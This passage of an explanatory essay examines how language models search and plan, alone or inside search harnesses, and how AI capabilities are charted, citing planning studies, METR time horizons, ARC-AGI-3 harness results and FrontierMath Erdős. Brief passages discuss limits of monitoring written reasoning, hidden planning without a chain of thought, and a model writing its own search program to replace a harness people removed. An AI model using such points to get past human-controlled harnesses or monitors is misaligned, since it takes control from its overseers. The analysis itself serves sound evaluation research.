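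There is also evidence that the states a model writes down affect its answer. In an earlier attempt at the 8-puzzle described above, Gemini 2.5 Pro slid the 6 down but wrote a board on which the 2 had moved as well. It then slid the 1, which was legal on the written board but illegal on the real one, and the same move appeared in its final answer. If the model had tracked the real board internally and not relied on the written ones, it should not have made this mistake. The evidence would be stronger if researchers changed one written board and checked whether the next move changed to match, as they do with hidden states in activation patching. None of the planning studies described here did that.

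A chain of thought can influence the answer but leave out part of the computation. Huang and colleagues trained probes on hidden states to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. The hidden states therefore contained some useful information that the models' judgements did not reflect, although 66% is not high. Because the test compared hidden states with judgements, it does not show whether the models' written reasoning accurately described how they reached those judgements.

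Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning has a similar gap. It lists all seven blocks above b3 without showing how it found each one among the shuffled facts. The model may have traced the stack inside its forward passes. But Google provides only a summary of the reasoning, so the full text may have included the missing steps.

A model that learned to search by imitation is still searching, just as a person is when they learn A* from a textbook and follow it on paper. A model searches if its evaluation of the alternatives decides what it does next. GPT-4 appears to search in this sense when AoT+ examples prompt it to, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with false boards. Gemini 3 Pro's shortest Blocksworld plans do not show that it searched, because a routine that never considers a second option can produce them.

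A model that searches by writing out candidate plans can be optimising even if none of its forward passes contains a search. The prompt usually states the objective, and the written reasoning contains the candidates. A person or a monitoring program may therefore be able to read which plans the model considered and why it rejected some of them, but not why it wrote down those plans and left out others.

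## What does a separate search algorithm add to a language model?

When a language model writes out a search, it has to keep track of which states it has reached, which it has ruled out and where to go back to. An ordinary program can do this quickly and without mistakes, so many systems split the work. A search program in the harness keeps the records and decides which state to explore next, while a language model answers questions about individual states. Researchers can remove one part at a time to test whether the harness does all the optimising and the model only makes suggestions.

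### One pass through the loop

Inside a search program, a language model can propose actions, predict the state that an action leads to, or score how promising a state looks. It can also write the search program itself and take no part in running it. In the loop below, the model does the first three jobs, marked in capitals, and ordinary code does the rest.

```
frontier = [(start state, empty plan)]
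while the budget lasts:
    take the entry with the best score off the frontier
    if its state meets the goal, return its plan
    for each action in PROPOSE(state, 3):
        next = PREDICT(state, action)
        if next is a new state:
            add (next, plan + action) to the frontier,
                scored by SCORE(next, goal)
```

*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) describes a small problem that shows how this works. A ferry with room for one car has to swap two cars between two docks. At the start, the ferry and car 1 are at dock 1, and car 2 is at dock 2. PROPOSE might return "board car 1" and "sail to dock 2". Given "board car 1", PREDICT should return "car 1 is on the ferry, the ferry is at dock 1, and car 2 is at dock 2". SCORE should rate this state above the one where the empty ferry has sailed, so the program explores it next. Five more actions (sail,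 unload, board car 2, sail back, unload) reach the goal.

Mistakes in the three jobs have different consequences. If PROPOSE never lists an action, the search cannot find any plan that needs it. If PREDICT gets a state wrong, the search may return a plan that fails when someone carries it out. A bad score does less harm if the budget is large, because the program may still come back to the neglected state.

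The loop also requires many calls to the model. Exploring one state takes up to seven: one for the proposals, three for the predictions and three for the scores. The 200,000 or so positions that DeepCubeAI generated for an average Rubik's cube would take about 470,000 calls.

### From a thought experiment to Tree of Thoughts

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, Gao (2020) proposed combining a language model with a search program in *Building AGI Using Language Models*. Gao thought that GPT-3 could not pursue goals, but that the search program could supply one. The program would prompt the model to list what someone could do in a given situation and to predict how many paperclips they would have after a certain sequence of actions. It would then use Monte Carlo tree search to combine the answers and choose an action.

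The state would be a piece of text, which the model would summarise and prune as new observations arrived. Actions could be as general as "figure out the cheapest way to buy paperclips", because the model could break them into smaller steps and finally into code or key presses. Gao called this a thought experiment because GPT-3 was too poor at predicting consequences, and the proposal relied on larger models becoming much better at it.

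Tree of Thoughts (Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to written problem-solving. The model writes several possible next steps for a partial solution and judges how promising each one is, while a separate program searches over sequences of steps. Hirsch and colleagues object that this relies on the model judging its own work well, which earlier experiments had called into question.

In the position paper *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) object to how many model calls these searches need. Because every step needs calls to a model, designers limit the depth and width of the search, which may then miss a plan that exists. The search may also return an invalid plan, since the model decides which steps are possible. Katz and colleagues add that none of this work carries over to the next problem.

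*TESS* (2026), which describes a planner for household robots, distinguishes searching over a model's outputs from searching over an environment's states and actions. Each node in Tree of Thoughts is text that the model wrote, and that text may describe a situation that no legal action leads to. Searching over the environment's states avoids this problem and, with a reliable transition model, can guarantee that the plan is correct.

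### Moving the state out of the model

Hirsch and colleagues measured how well language models from 2023 and 2024 kept track of states in five planning problems. GPT-4 Turbo correctly described the state after a sequence of actions in 69% of cases, and picked the one legal action out of four in 71%. Models often put an object in two places at once or ignored an action.

SimPlan therefore uses a conventional planning tool to supply the exact state and the list of legal actions. A language model estimates how likely each action is to be the right one, and a search program extends whichever partial plan has the highest average estimate. The language model is small (the text-reading half of Flan-T5 base) and was trained on solved problems, so the results are weak evidence about large models that only receive a prompt.

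On problems whose solutions averaged 357 actions, SimPlan solved 56% in Blocksworld, 100% in Ferry and 86% in Minigrid, a grid with locked doors. When Hirsch and colleagues stopped updating the state, these figures fell to 0%, 0% and 64%. The search program still ran, but it could not make up for a model that lacked the current state.

SimPlan needed training with shuffled object names as well as accurate states. Success fell just as far without the shuffling, because the training problems had only two to five blocks and the test problems had up to 25, some with names the model had not been trained on. A search program cannot correct a scoring function that fails on unfamiliar names either.

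In *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025) instead leave all three jobs (proposing, predicting and scoring) to the model and try to make it better at them. After each attempt at a task, their agent extracts short facts, such as which container holds an object or which action led to failure. It adds these facts to the prompts for all three jobs, then looks a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers report that the agent improved with experience on a text version of a frozen-lake game and on simulated household tasks.

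Their theoretical analysis helps to show what a better search can fix. It bounds how much reward an agent of this kind loses compared with an ideal one:

loss ≲ 2ε_sim ÷ (1 − γ) + ε_plan + C δ_model ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε_sim measures what the facts leave out, δ_model measures errors in predicting the next state and reward, ε_plan is the loss from imperfect search, and C is a constant. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. If γ is 0.95, the bound multiplies ε_sim by 40 and δ_model by 400C. A better search program reduces only ε_plan. The formula gives an upper limit for an idealised agent, so it doesn't predict any real agent's score. It shows why small prediction errors can outweigh the benefit of a good search in long tasks.

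### Dividing the credit in bits

With Yudkowsky's measure, we can estimate how much of the optimising a model does and how much a search program does. Suppose a puzzle offers 30 legal moves at every turn and the planner looks four moves ahead. There are 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sequences, so finding the best one counts as log₂ 810,000 = 19.6 bits of optimisation. The model keeps three moves at each step, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 sequences, a reduction by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The search program evaluates all 81 and picks the best, which adds the other 6.3 bits. By this count, the model does about two-thirds of the optimising.

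The calculation assumes that the best of the 810,000 sequences is among the 81. The figure of 13.3 bits measures only how many sequences the model discarded, not whether it discarded the best one. A program that kept three random moves at each step would also leave 81 sequences, but they would include the best one only once in 10,000 attempts. A model that kept the right move 90% of the time at each step would still lose the best sequence in 34% of cases.

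If the best sequence is not among the 81, we can score the one the search picks by its rank among all 810,000. The search still contributes 6.3 bits by picking the best of 81, and the model contributes the rest.

| Overall rank of the best surviving sequence | Total bits | From the search | From the model's pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
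| 100,000 | 3.0 | 6.3 | −3.3 |

The best of 81 random sequences would rank about 10,000th, so the model's pruning in the third row was no better than chance. In the last row it was worse than chance, because the model systematically threw away good moves.

The split also depends on what each part could have done alone. If a fast simulator could evaluate all 810,000 sequences, the search would reach the same result without the model, so the model would save a great deal of work but add no bits. If instead the model alone would have written a sequence that ranked 1,000th, worth 9.7 bits, adding the search would be worth 10.0 bits, not 6.3.

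The search program needs a score for each of the 81 sequences. If the scores come from the language model, the 6.3 bits depend on the model as well. A division into bits is therefore useful only if it comes with a description of what each part did and what the comparison was.

### Testing the parts separately

A fair test of the claim about the harness needs at least three systems: a search without the model, the model without the search, and both together. Hirsch and colleagues ran a comparison close to this, and included a baseline that chose legal actions at random. Their search without a language model prioritised states in which more of the goals were complete. For the model without a search, they trained a version of Code Llama to write whole plans.

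| Share of long problems solved | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Depots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Search that counts completed goals | 0% | 100% | 96% | 0% | 22% |
| Language model that writes the plan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| SimPlan (model, search and exact states) | 56% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 86% |

The claim holds in Ferry and nearly holds in Grippers, where a robot carries balls between rooms. Counting goals was enough there, so the language model added almost nothing. In Minigrid, the language model that wrote whole plans without search did as well as SimPlan. In Blocksworld and in Depots, which involves moving and stacking crates, only the combination of a language model and search solved any problems. The comparison is imperfect because the two language models differ and only SimPlan's received exact states.

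In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters entirely on text records of board games. Given a position and a move, the model writes the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each, so it can do all three jobs in the loop. On chess positions unlike any in normal play, it updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time.

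They combined this model with Monte Carlo tree search and compared the combination with the model alone and with a tree search that used random moves in place of the model. Ratings in each game are relative to the random version, which is set to 0. A simulation is one pass through the search tree.

| Game | Search with random moves, 100 simulations | Model alone | Both, 100 simulations | Both, most simulations tested |
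|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0 | 1,367 | 1,435 | 1,707 (2,000 simulations) |
| Chess with shuffled starting positions | 0 | 1,278 | 1,377 | 1,602 (2,000 simulations) |
| Connect Four | 0 | 98 | 342 | 499 (1,000 simulations) |
| Hex | 0 | 713 | 884 | 1,048 (500 simulations) |

In chess, the harness clearly does not do all the optimising. Adding the model to a search of 100 simulations raised the search's rating by 1,435 points. The same search raised the model's rating by 68 points, enough to score about 60% in games against the model alone. A search of 2,000 simulations raised the model's rating by 340 points, enough to score about 88%. Schultz and colleagues caution that the systems with search would be too slow for the fast games on which their standard chess ratings are based.

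In Connect Four, the model alone was only 98 points better than the random version, and 100 simulations added another 244. A player has at most seven moves each turn, so random games may already reveal a lot about a position. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the games explains the difference, but say this needs more research. Part of the 244-point gain may also come from a better way of reading the model's estimates, which in this game they used only with the search. In chess, that change alone added 50 points.

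This model's training text included move values from Stockfish and other game engines, so the model had amortised those engines' searches, much as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network had. "Model alone" therefore means only that no search program ran during the game.

Schultz and colleagues also moved the search into the model. They wrote small search trees as text and trained the model to produce one before choosing a move. In one chess position, the model first preferred a move to d6, but after writing out the continuations it found the only winning move, a capture on g6. It produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time and played better when it wrote larger trees. The researchers designed the search procedure, but the model carried it out without a separate program. Almost the same procedure can therefore count as search by the model or by the harness, depending on which one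 runs it.

### Fifteen models in the same evolutionary search

Some search programs look for a complete solution instead of a sequence of actions. In an evolutionary search, a program keeps a pool of solutions, selects good ones as parents, produces variations on them and discards the worst. Traditional versions make random changes to the parents. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model read up to three parents with their scores and write a better solution.

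The study tested 15 models, none newer than 2025, on eight tasks in four families: planning routes, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each run lasted 30 generations, usually with ten new solutions in each. Every model used the same program, the same rule for selecting parents and the same starting pool.

The final scores depended on the language model as well as the search program. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' final averages ranged from 59.3 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 81.6 for Mistral-24B-Instruct. GPT-4o scored highest when the models answered directly, with 53.3 to Mistral's 42.8, but reached only 77.4 in the search.

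The search still helped every model. The average score rose from 36.8 for direct answers to 70.3 at the end, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 35 points to 22. However, the direct score was the best of only 12 answers, while a full run could produce about 300. Keeping the best of 300 answers instead of 12 would add about 4.6 bits by itself. The shared starting pool also helped, since GPT-3.5-turbo's average was already 45.8 after one generation, compared with 18.0 for its direct answers. The study doesn't compare the models with random changes to the parents, so we can't tell how much the same program would achieve without a language model.

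Zhang and colleagues found that successful models made frequent small improvements to the parent solutions they were given, while weaker models jumped to very different solutions. Some correlation is expected, because a run that often improves on its best solution will usually end with a good one. To test the link further, they replaced some of the new solutions with ones from a second model, which was about as good at answering directly but worse at improving parents. On route planning and bin packing, the final result got steadily worse as more solutions came from the second model. They treat the ability to refine solutions as a property of the whole system, including the prompt and the sampling settings.

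A model's expectations about the objective matter too. *Searching with Intuition* (Kaashoek, 2025) studied searches for texts that scored highly on various objectives, some more intuitive than others. Models could improve a text even without a description of the objective, but they did worse when the objective conflicted with their expectations of good text. Kaashoek traces the failures to the models' inability to take small steps in the right direction, which a better search strategy would not fix.

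### When the model writes the search program

Katz and colleagues recommend using language models before the search instead of during it. A model can write the code that lists legal actions, predicts the next state, tests for the goal or estimates the distance to it. It can also translate a problem into PDDL for an existing planner, or write a policy, a program that chooses an action directly in each state. People can test this code once and then run it on every problem of the same kind without calling the model again.

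Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested how good such programs can be. (OR is operations research, the mathematics of running systems such as warehouses and queues.) At Baek's level 0, which the study did not test, the model chooses every action. At level 1, it returns a solution to one problem, and at level 2 it returns an algorithm for a whole class of problems. The algorithm must not call a language model, because otherwise it could pass each problem back to one.

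In one class of problems, a shop decides how much stock to order each period. Orders arrive several periods later, and customers who find an item out of stock don't come back for it. The model could run Python code while it worked, for up to an hour in total. On the six problems small enough to solve exactly, Baek compared the cost of each model's answer with the lowest possible cost.

| Model | Release | Worst excess cost, one problem at a time | Worst excess cost, one algorithm for the class |
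|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 8.18% | 79.01% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.07% | 3.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.07% | 0.14% |

Across all 19 problems in this class, including those too large to solve exactly, GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm achieved costs 1.27% lower on average than the best method from the study that supplied the problems. The model wrote the algorithm in about ten minutes, and the algorithm then needed about three seconds to prepare for each new problem.

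The algorithm predicts how much stock will be left when a new order arrives and how uncertain that figure is. It then orders enough to reach a target, with an adjustment for the uncertainty. During the three seconds of preparation, the program simulates many values for the target and the adjustment and keeps the pair with the lowest cost. The model reduced an enormous space of ordering policies to two numbers, and an ordinary search chose their values. The model and the search divided the work as they did in the example with 81 sequences, except that here the model pruned once for the whole class.

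The formula extends a published policy by one term, and Baek notes that the other cases examined also adapt existing ideas. The study cannot separate what the models derived from what was in their training data. It also gave the models each problem in exact mathematical form. When Baek asked for one algorithm to cover every kind of queueing network, it performed much worse than separate algorithms for each kind. *DGA2D* (2026), a paper on a related method, is more cautious and describes generating complete, consistently competitive algorithms as still difficult.

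Models do much worse when they also have to work out the mathematical problem from a description in words. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on retail problems with several interacting constraints. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that ran and produced a solution in 91.1% of cases, but only 0.5% were correct formulations of the problem. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. When the formulation is wrong, the search program may find the best solution to a different problem from the one described.

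Published successes can also give too favourable a picture. Peran and colleagues report that FunSearch, a system in which a language model evolves programs, found its most famous mathematical result in only 4 of 140 runs.

### What is left of the claim about the harness?

Baek's algorithms run without a language model, so at that stage the search is direct optimisation, and the harness does all of it. But the quality of the harness depended on which model wrote it. With the same prompt and computing budget, the worst excess cost ranged from 0.07% to 79% across models. The model that wrote the harness therefore supplied much of what made the search effective.

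In newer systems, the division of work between the language model and the harness changes during the task, and the model decides much of what the harness does. In *Schema* (2026), a language model explores an unfamiliar environment and writes a program that predicts what its actions will do. The model then chooses a search method, such as A*, or writes its own, and sets the limits on depth and running time. The harness runs the search and checks each prediction as the agent acts. *Online Automated Algorithm Design with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by having models rewrite the search algorithm during the search.

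A harness can still limit a model if people write the program that makes the final check on its actions. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) proves that in its system every action is applicable when the agent takes it, whatever the language model proposed, because a separate program checks the remaining plan from the current state. This guarantee covers only whether an action is possible under the program's rules, so a harmful action that the rules allow would pass the check.

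The claim about the harness is therefore reassuring only while people control the harness. A developer who removes the search program from a chess system knows that the remaining model will play without it. But a model that can write a good search program, like the one in Veedrac's story about paperclips, can replace the missing one if it can also run code.

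## Where does a language model belong on a plot that compares AI systems?

If a language model can write its own search program, a chart could show the model alone or the model together with the program. A small change to the harness can also move the model's point on the chart a long way. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 98.6% with another, at the same reasoning setting. The meaning of either score also depends on the chart's axes, which differ greatly among commonly used charts.

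### A single scale of intelligence

The simplest plot is a single line. Yudkowsky's post *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on one, with the last two almost touching, to suggest that a machine could pass through the whole human range quickly. Such a line requires that we can rank any two minds, and its distances are meaningful only if intelligence has a unit.

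The best argument for a single scale is that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and language models show a similar pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led in September with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. A single index is convenient for following progress over several years, when newer models do better on almost everything.

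It is less useful for choosing between models of the same age. Astra had the highest index for mathematics, at 170, but Fable 5.1 had a higher index than Astra for software engineering, at 167 to 164. Results differ even more between narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to serve models to users. An average of these figures depends on how often each kind of task comes up.

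Adding animals to the plot makes the problem worse, because an octopus, a sheepdog and a language model have hardly any tasks in common. Even without shared tasks, anything that achieves an outcome can be given a score for optimisation power, in bits. But the score depends on an ordering of outcomes and a baseline, and no obvious choice of either suits both a mouse finding cheese and a model writing a sonnet.

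### Performance against breadth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares AI systems on two axes, performance and breadth. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general. The paper classed the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

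The performance axis measures optimisation power with skilled people as the baseline. Half of them can match a system at the 50th percentile, so it scores 1 bit. A system at the 90th percentile scores 3.3 bits, and one at the 99th scores 6.6. The top level has no fixed value, because a system that beats all of 1,000 people scores at least 10 bits and the comparison can't show how many more. Two chess engines that beat every human would share a square even if one always beat the other.

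Placing a system on the breadth axis requires a list of tasks. A general system gets a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, so its rating depends on which tasks are on the list and whether, say, French and Spanish translation count as one task or two. Morris and colleagues also chose to ignore how a system works. A chess engine and a complete table of best moves would therefore occupy the same square, although only the engine searches.

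### Capability against time

Other charts put capability on the vertical axis and release dates on the horizontal one. The best known comes from METR, which measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results. In outline, the curve is

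P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a human expert takes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is not the time the model itself spends, which is usually several times shorter.

Human time, plotted on the vertical axis, is only a partial measure of how difficult a task is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The times also depend on whom METR measures. Its experts are skilled but new to each task, and someone who already knew the code would be faster.

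METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a person as exact, even when few people finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The slope of METR's line is therefore more reliable than its height, unless METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

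The choice of tasks also matters. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph's tasks are unrealistic because a program can score every answer, no other agents are involved, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also considers the human sample too small and biased to support the conclusions people draw.

A model that solves nearly every task is also hard to place, because only its failures can show where its limit is. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had already added harder tasks by then. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which shifted the horizons of models it had already measured. By May, METR was warning that figures above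 16 hours were unreliable.

METR revised its measurements again in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A chart built only from tasks that a program can mark would not have shown either weakness.

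Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such charts greatly overstate what models can do in real work. OpenAI's figures give this some support. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts 50% success at tasks of roughly two to three hours, well below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The agents, the tasks and the ways of estimating human time all differ, so neither figure disproves the other. But METR's estimate would have been too optimistic as a forecast of success inside OpenAI.

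### Four systems on one plot

Suppose we plot breadth horizontally and optimisation power vertically, measuring power against random outputs. If a chess position has 30 legal moves and one of them is best, choosing it scores 4.9 bits, and doing so for 40 moves in a row scores 196 bits. A base model's fluent paragraph of 100 tokens scored 1,261 bits against random strings. The base model would appear more than six times as high as a perfect chess engine, simply because there are far more strings of tokens than sequences of legal moves.

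The order reverses when skilled people are the baseline. The best chess engines beat every human player, while most writers can write a paragraph as fluent as a language model's.

| System | Breadth | Height against random outputs | Height against skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | 196 bits for 40 best moves | Above every player |
| Base model | Almost any kind of text | 1,261 bits for a fluent paragraph | About 0 for fluency |
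| Reasoning model | Most tasks with a written answer | Higher than the base model if the text must also be correct | Varies widely between tasks |
| Language model with outside search | Tasks for which the search has states, actions and a score | Usually higher than the same model without search | Highest where a program can check the result |

The reasoning model scores higher than the base model only under a stricter ordering, one that requires answers to be correct as well as fluent. On fluency alone, the two models score the same. If only one fluent answer in a thousand is correct, finding it adds about 10 bits to the score for fluency.

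The points move again if the vertical axis measures how much a system searches, which is optimisation in the structural sense. The chess engine stays near the top, but a complete table of best moves falls to the bottom even though it plays equally well. The language model with external search belongs near the top only if the harness counts as part of the system. Without the harness, its place is as unsettled as the base model's. If the axis measures optimisation in the behavioural sense, the base model drops close to the bottom, because its text does not return to a target after a disturbance.

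Both coordinates can change depending on what we count as part of the system. Including a search program usually moves the point higher but may also reduce the system's breadth, because the program works only where someone has supplied the legal actions and a way to score the results. If the model can write that program itself, as in Baek's experiments, the system regains some of that breadth.

The boundary can also exclude the chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. Its result was in line with the UK AI Security Institute's 30-minute estimate, which covered only mathematics. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had made a median forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the estimate has the same problem with easy tasks as METR's.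 It is still one of the more useful points on the plot for anyone worried about hidden planning.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A player must explore each game, work out its rules and discover its goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed, so a system scores higher if it learns quickly. Because one game can last hundreds of moves, the score depends heavily on what the system remembers.

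ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day Astra launched, gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model's thinking carries forward only through the visible notes it chooses to write. Two months earlier, OpenAI had examined the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

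The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, it summarises the earlier part instead of cutting it off. OpenAI calls this compaction. Astra can therefore build on a theory it formed about the game fifty moves ago. In the Standard harness, it can do this only if it wrote the theory down.

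| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two most widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the two harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Memory mattered more than effort here. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

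Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement in about two months. Sol would have gained from better memory too. In OpenAI's experiment on the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction.

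Neither harness searches on the model's behalf, so outside search of the kind SimPlan uses does not explain the Provider Adapter's advantage. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no such help.

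### Bare model, strongest system or curve?

One policy is to plot the bare model, or something as close to it as possible. The best argument is that a comparison of models should hold everything else constant. If every company used its own harness, the plot would also measure the skill of the engineers who built the harnesses. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC Prize's games with a minimal interface. The bare model is also the right thing to plot when the question is what the network learned in training.

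An agent needs some harness to play a game, though, and even a minimal one can favour some models over others. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them in unfamiliar conditions. A shared harness also doesn't have to be minimal. For its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI gives every model the same tools, including persistent memory, subagents, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 papers.

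For judging danger, it makes more sense to plot the strongest system anyone has built from a model. An attacker will pick the harness that works best, even if it makes comparisons with other models unfair. If a model fails to break into a network with poor tools but succeeds with good ones, a test with only the poor tools makes it look safer than it is. OpenAI makes a commercial version of this argument when it recommends testing models with the settings its own products use.

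Nobody knows the strongest system that could be built around a given model. The best result so far is a lower bound, which can rise for months while the model stays the same. It also favours models that many people have tried to improve. A new model might rank below an old one only because engineers have had less time to build tools for it.

The remaining policy is to plot performance as a curve against the compute or money spent. This is mainly useful because the curves can show where one system overtakes another. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes such a comparison between AI agents and people trying to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run and calculated each one's "expenditure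 horizon", the budget at which the model and people achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. An agent at the top of that range would be ahead of people on a plot drawn at $1,000 but behind them on one drawn at $10,000.

Spending is an awkward horizontal axis, though. In the Standard harness, Astra's most expensive run scored 35.2% and its cheapest scored 62.7%, because a system that understands the game sooner makes fewer requests. The testers chose the effort setting, but the cost depended on how many requests the system made. A curve should therefore show the spending limit that the testers set, or be labelled as showing what the system actually spent.

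People are hard to place on this axis as well. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. A person's position on the axis therefore changes by a factor of about 19,000 depending on which cost we count.

Even so, curves are the best choice when testers have the resources to produce them for several harnesses, because they contain most of what the other two plots would show. The curve for a minimal harness shows how the model does with little help. The highest curve at each budget shows the strongest system tested so far, and the gap between the two shows how much a better harness improves performance.

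### Two solutions or five?

Comparing AI systems at a single budget can hide information, as the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark shows. It consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026) designed the benchmark because earlier reports of AI solving open problems were not systematic. Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

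In the first results in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied agent setups, and it solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
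| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's rules. Astra also solved the first two problems on every attempt, which suggests that its benchmark score of two was not luck. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

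Epoch AI says the figure of five is not a benchmark score, because it gave different problems different numbers of attempts. The figure also can't be a second point on a spending curve, because the agent setup changed along with the budget. But it shows that the strongest system built from Astra can do more than the official score implies.

Requiring a Lean proof also lowers the score, because a model that found a correct argument but ran out of money while translating it into Lean would score nothing. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

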